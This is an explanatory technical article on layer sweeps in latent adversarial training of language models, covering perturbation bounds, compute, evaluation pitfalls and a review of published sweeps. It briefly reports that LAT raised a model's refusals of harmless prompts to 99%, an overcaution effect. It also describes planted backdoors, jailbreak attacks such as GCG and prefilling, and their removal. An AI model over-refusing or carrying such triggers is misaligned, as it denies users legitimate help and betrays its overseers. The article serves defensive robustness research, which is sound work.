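# Layer sweeps in latent adversarial training of language models

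## What latent adversarial training does at a chosen layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving well when its internal activations are disturbed. During training, an optimizer searches for a small change to the activations that makes the network fail, and a second optimization step adjusts the network's weights to remove the failure. In a language model, the optimizer applies the change to the hidden activations at a chosen layer. A model with 32 layers has 32 places to apply it, plus the token embeddings before the first layer. A layer sweep trains the same model several times, varying only where the change is applied, and compares the results.

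Latent adversarial training (LAT) grew out of ordinary adversarial training, in which the optimizer alters the input. Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019) introduced the name in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, after they found that image classifiers trained to resist altered images still failed under small changes to their hidden layers. In language models, prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so no gradient leads smoothly from one prompt to a worse one, but gradient methods do work on hidden activations, which are vectors of real numbers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that the token embeddings are the first latent state. Perturbing them during training (embedding-space adversarial training) is therefore the shallowest point in a layer sweep,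 and they use it as the baseline for LAT.

### The residual stream and the cut at layer l

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a chat model, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

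$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector $\delta$ added after layer $l$ stays in it all the way to the output unless a later layer's output cancels it. Every later layer also takes the altered stream as input, so its contribution to the sum changes too. The outputs of layer $l$ and the layers before it don't change in that forward pass.

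LAT therefore treats the model as two functions. The first part, $f$, consists of the embedding and layers 1 to $l$; it maps a text of $s$ tokens to an array of $s$ vectors. The second part, $g$, consists of the remaining layers and maps that array to probabilities for the next token. Casper and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

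Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the desired output, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation bound, the largest norm $\delta_i$ may have. The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation for each example under the current weights. The outer minimization changes the weights $\theta$ on both sides of the cut to reduce the loss under these perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective with $f(x_i+\delta_i)$ in place of $f(x_i)+\delta_i$.

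Many of the states $f(x)+\delta$ are ones that no prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a failure that only a rare prompt would trigger may lie a short distance away in activation space, where the optimizer can find it without anyone guessing the prompt. But the optimizer may also find states that the model will never occupy in use, and some of the training then goes toward those states. To reduce this problem, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed activations in the batch.

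Latent adversarial training (LAT) is based on the hypothesis that hidden activations represent concepts more abstractly than tokens do, so attacking them can engage the mechanisms behind a bad behaviour more directly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) say their results support but do not yet confirm the idea that LAT removes the circuitry responsible.

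### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

The "adversary" in LAT is the optimization of $\delta$ together with the loss that guides it. In the objective above, the adversary is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on the desired output without aiming for a particular failure. If the desired output is a refusal, pushing the model toward either bomb-making instructions or gibberish raises the loss. The advantage is that training requires no examples of the failure.

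Sheshadri and colleagues train against a targeted adversary, which lowers the loss on a particular bad output $\tilde{y}$. This takes more data: for each prompt $x$, a harmless completion $c$ and a harmful completion $r$. Their losses for jailbreak training are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(c \mid f(x)+\delta)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(r \mid f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

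The perturbation minimizes the attack loss and the weights minimize the defence loss. In each loss, the first term favours one completion and the second penalizes the other. The two losses are identical except that $c$ and $r$ are swapped.

These two losses pull in opposite directions, but neither is exactly the negative of the other. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) instead uses a single quantity, the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one, which the perturbation maximizes and the weights minimize. The term $-\log(1-P(r))$ flattens out near zero once the harmful completion has become improbable. Subtracting the ordinary loss on that completion gives a term with no lower bound, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights to make the completion even less probable. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026),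 which applies LAT against information leaks, uses $-\log(1-P(r))$ and also drops any token from that term once its log-probability is below −5.

The bad output can be something other than dangerous text, such as agreement with an undesirable personality statement. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary steers the model toward that agreement, and the weight update trains the model to disagree despite the steering.

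Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on Llama-3-8B-instruct. Untargeted training reduced general performance less than targeted training did, but more than refusal training alone. Against most attacks, the untargeted model was about as robust as the targeted one or slightly less so. It was much less robust against two: prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that breaks the refusal. Because the comparison covers only one model, it supports little more than a preference for targeting when examples of the failure are available.

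### One training step

Suppose we add the perturbation at layer 8 of a 32-layer model. The training step begins with an ordinary forward pass through layers 1 to 8, which gives the clean activations $f(x)$.

The weights then stay fixed while projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts the perturbation. For a targeted adversary with step size $\eta$, each iteration is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big).$$

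The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves $\delta$ unchanged if its norm is within $\epsilon$ and otherwise scales it down to norm $\epsilon$. An untargeted adversary steps in the direction that raises the loss on $y$. Since $\delta$ enters after layer 8, each iteration needs to run only layers 9 to 32, forward and backward.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 16 PGD iterations with step size 0.001 and a bound of $\epsilon = 6.0$ in the $L_2$ norm (Euclidean length). *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses 8 iterations with the same step size and a bound of 2.0. Both papers use these settings for a fixed choice of four layers at once, and the settings are not results of a layer sweep. The strength of the attack also depends on the number and size of the steps. If they are too few or too short to reach the bound, the projection never acts,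 and a larger $\epsilon$ would change nothing. The same bound can also allow a much stronger perturbation at some depths than at others, since activation norms differ between layers.

Next, the training code runs the model with the perturbation $\delta$ held fixed, computes the defence loss, and uses an optimizer to update the weights. The sparse-autoencoder paper makes four weight updates per LAT iteration, and the leak-prevention paper makes two. Both train adapters. The sparse-autoencoder paper uses LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to the model's existing weight matrices.

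This update changes the later layers, and because the gradient also flows back through the cut into $f$, it changes layers 1 to 8 too if they are trainable. Training can therefore reduce the damage from $\delta$ by making $g$ less sensitive to it, or by moving the clean activations to a region where a perturbation of that size does less harm.

The last ingredient is a loss on benign data, computed with no perturbation. Without it, a model trained to refuse under attack has little to stop it from refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues add this benign loss to the defence loss and describe two versions:

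- Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary prompts and good answers, which they used for Llama 2.
- A penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the original model's predictions and the current model's, which they used for Llama 3.

They found that the KL version generally worked better. They guess that it preserves more of a capable model's abilities when the benign answers are poor by that model's standards. The leak-prevention paper uses both, giving the KL term half the weight of the fine-tuning term.

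Latent adversarial training takes more compute than plain fine-tuning, mostly because of the inner loop. Sheshadri and colleagues counted forward and backward passes and found that refusal training with perturbations at the embeddings and hidden layers took nine times the compute of refusal training alone.

### Which tokens carry the perturbation

The targeted method perturbs only the prompt's token positions, because the adversary computes its loss on one completion and the weight update uses another. The two texts share the prompt, but after it they differ in wording and usually in length. A vector tuned to the fifth token of a harmful reply therefore has no particular meaning at the fifth token of a refusal.

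This restriction makes depth matter because the perturbation can reach the completion's positions only through attention in the layers after $l$, where those positions attend to the altered prompt. The last prompt position is a partial exception, because its own output predicts the first token of the reply. If the perturbation comes after the final layer, no attention remains, so only that first token can change.

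The mismatch does not arise in unlearning, because the adversary and the weight update work on the same passage. Sheshadri and colleagues apply the perturbation to the passage itself in their loss.

### What the training is meant to protect against

LAT perturbs a model's activations during training to make the model behave well on inputs that its developers did not anticipate. Casper and colleagues write that the threat they have in mind is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". An attacker with that access could do something equivalent to fine-tuning the model.

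The score that matters in a layer sweep is the model's behaviour on unseen inputs, measured without perturbing its activations. A layer where training drives the perturbed loss almost to zero can still be a bad choice if new prompts cause the behaviour that training was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues warn that robustness to latent attacks could give developers a false sense of security.

Most of the published work concerns three kinds of failure. One is the **jailbreak**, a prompt that gets a model to produce text its safety training taught it to refuse, such as by using persuasion, a rarely used language or an optimized string of nonsense. The targeted adversary imitates the effect of a jailbreak by steering the model toward compliance.

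A **backdoor**, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Casper and colleagues planted eight in Llama-2-7b-chat, each pairing a keyword such as "alpha" with a nonsense sentence. A developer trying to remove a backdoor usually does not know the trigger, so the perturbation takes its place. Sheshadri and colleagues remove backdoors this way using direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss computed on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Their adversary minimizes the same loss with the labels swapped. The harmful replies come from a separate dataset, so the training needs neither the trigger nor samples of the triggered behaviour.

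**Unlearning** means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, ideally so that rephrased questions or a little retraining will not bring them back. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on the Harry Potter books and on hazardous biology and cybersecurity material. In these experiments, the adversary makes the text to be forgotten easier for the model to predict, and the weight update counters this effect.

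### What moves when l moves

Casper and colleagues report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues list the layer, the dataset and the perturbation size among the settings that needed the most care. Some effects of the choice follow from how LAT is constructed. As $l$ increases, $f$ grows and $g$ shrinks, so the perturbation is applied to activations that more layers have already processed, and fewer layers remain to amplify it, correct it or carry it to other positions.

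Each PGD iteration also takes less compute, because backpropagation can stop at the perturbed layer instead of continuing to the input. Altinisik (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, uses this to save compute when training encoder models, which produce representations of text rather than continuations. The method perturbs the layer whose activations vary along the fewest independent directions, and it cut GPU time by 25–33%.

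The compute saved can be predicted from the choice of layer $l$, but the effect on behaviour has to be measured. A sweep does this by varying $l$ from the first layers to the last, with the model, data and training schedule held fixed, and recording how performance on ordinary inputs and robustness to unseen ones change.

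## How to compare perturbations at different depths

Moving a perturbation from layer 4 to layer 28 also changes its size relative to the activations it is added to, the number of layers that process it, and the compute each training step takes. Researchers can attribute a difference in robustness to depth only if they control these other changes or at least report them.

### The same epsilon at layers with different norms

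In a hypothetical model, the residual stream has norm 12 at an early layer and 120 at a late one. A perturbation bound of 6 allows a change of up to 50% at the early layer and 5% at the late layer. If training at the early layer produces a more robust model, the reason may be the layer's depth, or that the bound there was ten times larger relative to the residual stream's norm.

The relative size matters because of how transformer blocks read the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" design, each block first normalizes the stream, which removes most of the information about its scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the forward computation therefore depends far more on a vector's direction than on its length. With RMSNorm, a widely used normalization, and leaving out its learned gains, a block reads $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.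 Adding a small $\delta$ changes that by about

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\delta_\perp}{\|h\|},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $h$. The largest angle through which a perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ can turn $h$ is $\arcsin(\epsilon/\|h\|)$, as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\|h\|$. For the invented model, this gives:

| | Early layer, norm 12 | Late layer, norm 120 |
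|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound of 6: share of the norm | 50% | 5% |
| Fixed bound of 6: largest rotation | 30° | 2.9° |
| Relative bound of 10%: allowed norm | 1.2 | 12 |
| Relative bound of 10%: largest rotation | 5.7° | 5.7° |

Residual-stream norms grow with depth in real models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the mean norm over 10 million tokens rose across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. A fixed bound equal to 50% of the norm at the start of those ranges would equal about 12%, 33% and 11% at the end. The invented tenfold ratio therefore exaggerates the growth measured in these three models, but a fourfold change in relative strength is still large. Norm growth would distort a sweep on Gemma much less than one on Qwen.

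*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the growth in the residual stream's norm to the stream's additive design and argues that later layers need increasingly large updates to rotate the representation. The same reasoning applies to an adversary's perturbation $\delta$.

Several LAT recipes use the same perturbation bound at every layer they perturb. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* applies a bound of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applies a bound of 2.0 at relative depths (layer number divided by number of layers) of roughly 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, in three models with 32, 36 and 42 layers. Matching relative depth puts the perturbations at corresponding places in the three models, but doesn't match their strength. A fixed bound would undermine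 a layer sweep, but it doesn't undermine either paper's claims because neither ranks layers.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports that attack success fell as the radius grew, with clearly diminishing returns beyond $\epsilon = 1$, and uses $\epsilon = 6$ so that its results sit on a plateau. If every layer in a sweep were on such a plateau, the exact radius would matter little. But the layer with the largest norm will generally need the largest radius to reach a plateau, so finding one with a set of layers doesn't establish one at each layer separately. A plateau also appears if the inner optimizer stops short of the bound, which logging the final norm of $\delta$ at each layer would reveal.

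*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) makes a more doubtful comparison. It perturbed the embeddings and encoder layers 1, 5 and 10, and found that perturbing the embeddings worked far better. The paper justifies its radius, $10^{-4}$, by measuring how much realistic textual noise shifts sentence embeddings. A radius that suits embeddings could be far too small or too large inside the encoder. Unless the radius also suited those layers, the gap may come from calibration and is not reliable evidence about depth.

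### Relative and normalized bounds

A relative bound sets $\epsilon_l = \rho\,\|h_l\|$ with the same proportion $\rho$ at every layer. Casper and colleagues used such a bound in their layer sweep on the text classifier DeBERTa, setting it as a proportion of the activation norm in each batch.

A relative bound equalizes the perturbation's relative size in the next block's input, but $\delta$ also affects the output directly. It travels along the residual stream to the final normalization, which divides by the norm of the last layer's stream no matter where the perturbation entered. A fixed bound therefore gives every layer the same direct influence, while a relative bound gives late layers more. In the invented model, a 10% bound lets the late adversary have ten times as much direct effect on the output as the early one. No single rule equalizes both routes, which is a good reason to run a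 sweep under more than one.

A relative bound also requires choosing which norm to use. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the norm at the first token position of Llama-3.1-8B spikes 310-fold at layer 2; Gemma-3-12B has an 11-fold spike at layer 7. Suppose that 99 tokens have norm 10 and the first has norm 3,100. The average is about 41, so a bound of 5% of the average allows a perturbation of norm 2, which is 20% of an ordinary token's norm. Layer 2 would then look like an unusually good or bad place to perturb because of a single token. Using the median norm or excluding the first position avoids this.

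Neurons within a layer also differ in how much they vary. For this problem, Casper and colleagues tried a normalized bound, which scales each coordinate of the perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation in the batch:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\max(\delta_i\cdot\sigma_i,\ \alpha)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ holds the standard deviations, the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and $\alpha$ is a small minimum. Neurons that vary a lot can therefore receive larger changes. (Read literally, the formula would replace every negative change with $\alpha$. The accompanying text describes $\alpha$ as enforcing a minimal *allowed* perturbation, so the intention was probably a floor on the scale $\sigma_i$.)

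They found no clear difference between the standard and normalized bounds in image classification, text classification or text generation. In each task, they compared the two bounds only at the layer they had already chosen, and they ran several values of $\epsilon$, which would compensate for any difference in overall scale. They therefore tested whether the shape of the allowed region matters within a layer, not whether one fixed radius is fair across layers.

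### Other settings that determine the attack's strength

A value of $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it bounds. A bound on the $L_2$ norm limits the length of the whole vector, while a bound on the $L_\infty$ norm, which *Small Data, Big Noise* uses, limits each coordinate separately. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, an $L_\infty$ radius of $10^{-4}$ allows an $L_2$ length of at most 0.0064 per token.

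The comparison also depends on whether the bound covers each token's vector or the whole array of vectors. A bound of 6 on an array of 100 tokens leaves 0.6 per token if the adversary spreads the change evenly. With a bound on the whole array, longer prompts get weaker perturbations at each position, and an adversary restricted to fewer positions can make larger changes at each. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* perturbs only the final 20 non-padding tokens in its LAT baseline, to match the suffix attacks it tests.

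The PGD step size should change with the bound. The gradient passed back through a normalization contains the factor $1/\|h\|$, so raw gradient steps tend to be smaller where the residual stream has a larger norm. With the same step size and number of steps at every layer, the perturbation may reach its bound at layer 4 and fall far short at layer 28. The circuit-guided paper avoids this in its LAT baseline by rescaling each gradient to length 1 and taking eight steps of length $\epsilon/5$, so five steps in a consistent direction reach the bound at any layer.

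### Which layers process the perturbed state

If the perturbation is added after layer 28 of 32, only the last four layers compute on a perturbed state. The defence loss still updates the first 28, but it doesn't train them to correct a perturbation already in the residual stream.

A fair sweep should therefore train the same weights in every run. If one run trained adapters in all layers and another trained them only after the perturbation, the comparison would mix the depth of the attack with the capacity of the defence. The circuit-guided paper separates the two in its method, which attacks one layer and trains a small correction at the same layer or a later one. For Pythia-1.4B on film reviews, the attack is at layer 4 and the correction at layer 12. The paper also compares early, middle and late placements of the correction and finds late ones much weaker against GCG. This comparison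 could easily be mistaken for a sweep of the perturbed layer.

### The shortcut near the output

Close to the output, the adversary has an easy option that has little to do with the behaviour developers want to remove. A language model scores each candidate token $v$ by taking the dot product of the normalized final vector with an output vector $u_v$. Suppose the model should write "no" and the adversary wants "yes". After the last layer, the adversary can simply add a vector in the direction $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$. For a small perturbation, the most it can shift the difference between the two scores is about

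$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\epsilon\,\|u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}\|}{\|h\|}.$$

A perturbation at a late layer can raise the output score for "yes" directly, even if no earlier computation favours that answer. The weight update then trains the model to withstand a push on its output scores. There is little reason to expect that to help against a jailbreak, which has to act through all the layers. A perturbation at an early layer has to work through the model's later computation, so it is more likely to set off the same internal steps as a real failure would.

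How much the adversary can use the shortcut depends on the task. In a classifier that reads its label from the last token, perturbing that token's final vector can change the label directly. In unlearning, the adversary perturbs the passage, so it can directly change the next-token prediction at every position. In targeted jailbreak training, the adversary perturbs only the prompt, so a perturbation after the last layer can affect only the first token of the reply.

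Researchers can leave the last few layers out of the sweep or restrict the adversary to a small fraction of the activations. If they keep the late layers, they can instead check the perturbed loss for signs of the problem. If the loss stays high throughout training, the adversary probably has too much freedom. If it falls quickly while attacks on the prompt still succeed, the model has probably learned little beyond blocking the shortcut.

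Late perturbations can help. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) perturbed the last layer of BERT, an encoder model, and reported robustness gains of 8.6% to 28.8% on three text-classification datasets. Whether the shortcut spoils training at a particular layer has to be measured.

### What each layer costs

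If the training code stores the clean activations, a PGD step at layer 4 of 32 reruns 28 layers, and a step at layer 28 reruns four. Altinisik and colleagues count $n-l+1$ layers per pass, compared with $n$ for a full pass. Their formula gives one more layer than these examples because it includes layer $l$ itself.

The inner loop takes one-seventh as much compute at layer 28 as at layer 4, but the whole training step takes 40% as much. These figures count one unit for running a layer forward, one for sending the gradient back through its activations and one for computing its weight gradients. Eight PGD steps take $8 \times 2 \times 28 = 448$ units at layer 4 and $8 \times 2 \times 4 = 64$ at layer 28. A clean pass and a perturbed pass that both update all the weights add $2 \times 3 \times 32 = 192$ units at either layer, for totals of 640 and 256. At layer 4, the inner loop takes 70% of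 the total, close to the two-thirds that *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates for eight PGD steps in LAT.

The saving in GPU time can be larger when the updates take little time compared with the inner loop. Altinisik and colleagues' encoder training took 25–33% of the GPU time that standard adversarial training needed.

A layer sweep can hold either the number of PGD steps or the amount of compute equal across layers. With equal steps, the sweep measures which layer gives the best result for the same procedure. With equal compute, late layers could have many more steps or training examples, and the sweep measures which layer gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute. Either choice is reasonable, but the two can rank the layers differently.

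### Clean performance and robustness together

Robustness alone isn't enough to identify the best layer, because a model that refuses every request also resists every jailbreak. The usual solution is to compare runs using a Pareto frontier. A run is on the frontier if no other run is at least as good on both clean performance and robustness and better on one of them. Casper and colleagues build their frontiers from several runs with different values of the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, each scored at several points in training. This avoids crediting a layer with an advantage that comes from stopping training earlier or using stronger attacks.

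In the circuit-guided paper, neither option was better on both clean accuracy and robustness. On film-review classification with Llama-3.1-8B, LAT at layer 4 had 95% clean accuracy and a 2% GCG success rate. Embedding-space training had 98% and 8%. The runs weren't matched, so these differences may not come from depth. The LAT run updated all the weights, while the embedding-space run trained LoRA adapters on a model compressed to 4-bit precision, with a different radius, number of PGD steps and loss weighting.

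The measure of clean performance must get worse when a model over-refuses. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, and a version with standard targeted LAT refused 99%. General-knowledge questions would not reveal this increase, since a model can refuse anything that sounds sensitive and still answer them. A sweep that measured clean performance only on general-knowledge questions could select the layer that produced the most indiscriminate refusals.

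Comparing layers also requires repeated runs. Casper and colleagues average three training runs per layer in their sweep, and Sheshadri and colleagues report means and standard errors over three seeds in their jailbreak experiments. Three runs are enough to reveal a very unstable setting but give only a rough estimate of the noise. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, the accuracies for encoder layers 1, 5 and 10 are 6.71%, 6.17% and 6.32%, each with a reported spread of about 2 points. These differences are too small relative to the spread to rank the layers. More seeds also don't remove the uncertainty from a small test set. An attack success rate of 14% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 points even if training is perfectly repeatable.

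### Choosing the layer on the test set

An alternative to a relative bound is to retune $\epsilon$ separately at each layer and compare the layers at their best settings. This avoids having to decide in advance which perturbation strengths are equivalent, but it requires more training runs. Eight layers, four radii and three seeds make 96 runs. Trying more settings also makes it more likely that the best result is partly due to luck.

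Suppose twelve combinations of layer and radius all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and we score each on its own random set of 100 examples. The lowest of the twelve scores will be just over 5% on average. We would then report a "best layer" with about half the attack success rate of a typical one, even though all twelve have the same true rate. Using the same 100 examples for every combination makes the scores correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

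*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* sweeps layer and radius jointly for its LAT baseline and reports the best setting for each model: layer 4 with $\epsilon = 1.0$ for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 with $\epsilon = 1.5$ for Qwen-2.5-3B, and layer 4 with $\epsilon = 0.5$ for Pythia-1.4B. It scores attacks on 100 examples. If the same examples were used to choose the settings, the reported attack success rates are somewhat too low, and the evidence for preferring layer 4 or 8 is weaker than it looks. Casper and colleagues also chose their layers by sweeping for high clean and robust performance, and they mention no separate validation set. They then compared LAT "in the optimal layer" with embedding-space training, which can perturb only one place, so LAT had more chances to get a good score.

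The remedy is to choose the layer and radius on one set of prompts and attacks and report results on another. This is harder for backdoors, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which layer best removes the backdoor. Choosing the layer by its score on the planted backdoors uses information that the method is meant to work without. A more realistic test would plant some backdoors for choosing the layer and different ones for the final score. Another useful check is to carry the settings over to a new model. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tuned its layers and radius on Qwen3-8B, then used them unchanged on Mistral-7B, where attack success fell by 82% on average. This is evidence that the whole recipe transfers, but not that those layers are the best ones for Mistral.

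### A checklist for reading a layer sweep

- Did the experimenters compare several layers under matched training, or only state the layer they settled on?
- Is the bound fixed, relative or normalized, and which norm does it use? For a fixed bound, look for activation norms at each layer.
- Does the bound cover each token or the whole sequence, and how does it treat the first token?
- Did the inner optimizer reach the bound at every layer?
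- Were the trainable weights, the data and the number of updates the same in every run?
- For layers near the output, did robustness to real prompts improve, or only the loss under perturbation?
- Did the runs have equal PGD steps or equal compute?
- Does the clean score include harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse?
- Are the differences between layers larger than the variation between seeds and the error from the size of the test set?
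- Did separate data choose the layer, and did the baseline get as much tuning?

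## Sweeps with untargeted perturbations in classifiers and text generators

Layer sweeps for LAT in language models begin with Casper and colleagues. They name a 2023 paper by Kitada and Iyatomi as the closest earlier work. That paper perturbed attention representations in BERT-sized models to improve generalization. Casper and colleagues instead perturbed the residual stream in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models against backdoors and kinds of attack absent from training. All their adversaries were untargeted.

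They worked with three models and looked for a layer that gave both high clean performance and high robustness.

| Model | Task | Where LAT perturbs | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Text classification | Layer 3 of 24 | Published layer sweep |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Text generation | Layer 4 of 32 | Preliminary experiments, no results by layer |
| ResNet-50 | Image classification | After the residual blocks, before pooling | Stated heuristic |

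The chosen layer has a relative depth of 0.125 in both language models. But without scores for Llama-2's other layers, we can't tell whether layer 4 performed clearly better than the rest or about as well as many of them.

"Perturb early" is a rule of thumb for transformers only. In the image classifier, a convolutional network called ResNet-50, the perturbation is applied close to the output. Casper and colleagues describe their heuristic as perturbing the first layer after the convolutions in such networks and "a relatively early layer in transformers". Perturbing an early layer gives up most of the compute that LAT can save.

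### The DeBERTa sweep

Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, to decide whether a text describes a person being injured. They used a dataset that Ziegler and colleagues built in 2022 to test how robust a classifier could become for high-stakes uses. Casper and colleagues counted examples marked "unsure" as injurious and balanced the two classes for training.

They scored each perturbed layer by clean and robust ROC-AUC, averaged over three runs. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen injurious text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Indiscriminate caution can make a chat model look robust, but a classifier can't improve its ROC-AUC by calling everything injurious. ROC-AUC doesn't show whether a particular cut-off score would work in use.

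Most early layers did well, and layer 3 did best. Casper and colleagues plot the scores but don't report the size of layer 3's lead, so the sweep is stronger evidence for perturbing an early layer than for choosing layer 3 in particular. With three runs per layer, layer 3 could have scored highest by chance even if several nearby layers are equally good.

The sweep used a relative bound, which gives adversaries at late layers more direct influence on the output, so some of the advantage of early layers might come from the bound. Repeating the sweep with a fixed bound would test this.

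The task also blurs the difference between untargeted and targeted adversaries, because a classifier with two classes has only one way to be wrong. If the model gives the correct label probability $p$, the two adversaries work on

$$\text{untargeted: maximize } -\log p, \qquad \text{targeted: minimize } -\log(1-p).$$

Both adversaries minimize $p$. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. The DeBERTa result may therefore also apply to targeted training of two-class classifiers. It is less reliable for untargeted training of text generators, where the adversary can raise the loss by pushing the model toward any of a vast number of wrong continuations.

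Layer 3 is also a surprising choice given that Altinisik and colleagues improved the robustness of BERT, another encoder, by perturbing its last layer. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models, data, bounds and attacks all differ, but they make it hard to say that encoders in general need an early perturbation.

### What layer 3 gained over the embeddings

For the main classifier experiment, Casper and colleagues first planted eight trojans, each a single mislabelled example copied 250 times into the training data. A usual backdoor has a trigger that can appear in many different inputs, but removing one of these trojans requires the classifier to unlearn the wrong label it memorized for one particular text.

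They then fine-tuned the classifier on clean data, with no adversarial text, in three ways: with LAT at layer 3, with embedding-space adversarial training, and with random perturbations of the hidden activations. They tested the resulting classifiers on held-out examples, the eight trojans, and deceptive examples that people had written for the original dataset's adversarial test sets.

Casper and colleagues compared the methods by the area under each one's Pareto frontier. LAT improved this area 1.1% more than embedding-space training did for the human-written attacks and 1.0% more for the trojans.

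These gains are small, and LAT didn't outperform the other methods everywhere on the frontier. It did best around the "elbow", where a model gives up little on either measure. A developer who cared almost entirely about clean performance, or almost entirely about robustness, might have done as well or better with another method.

LAT's advantage from having many layers to choose among could also account for part of a 1% gain. In addition, the trojan score rests on only eight examples. These make at most 16 pairs of one injurious and one harmless text, when the examples are divided evenly between the classes. If a single pair changes order, ROC-AUC moves by at least 0.0625, which is too coarse a step to measure a 1% improvement well.

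The effects were much larger for ResNet-50. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after planting four trojans triggered by a small patch and four triggered by a natural feature of the image. They tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT improved the area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the attacks, 68% more for the patch trojans and 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the 18 kinds of attack.

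Their image experiment therefore supports LAT as a method much more strongly than their text classifier does. The image results provide little evidence about which layer to perturb in a transformer, since the architecture, the input type and the position of the perturbation all changed together.

### Random perturbations as a control

Perturbing activations during training could help even without an adversary, because noise makes a network less likely to rely on fragile details. Any disturbance at layer 3 might have this effect. Casper and colleagues therefore also trained models under random latent perturbations with the same norm as the LAT perturbations. If LAT does better, the adversary's choice of direction adds a benefit beyond that of random noise.

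The two kinds of perturbation have very different effects on the loss, even when their norms are equal. For a small $\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}(h+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \nabla_h\mathcal{L}\cdot\delta.$$

The adversary can align $\delta$ with the gradient and raise the loss by about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\|$. A random direction in $n$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it typically changes the loss by only $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\|/\sqrt{n}$, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 coordinates per token, so a text of 100 tokens has $n = 409{,}600$ and the random perturbation has about $1/\sqrt{n} = 1/640$ of the adversary's effect on the loss. This approximation becomes less accurate for larger perturbations.

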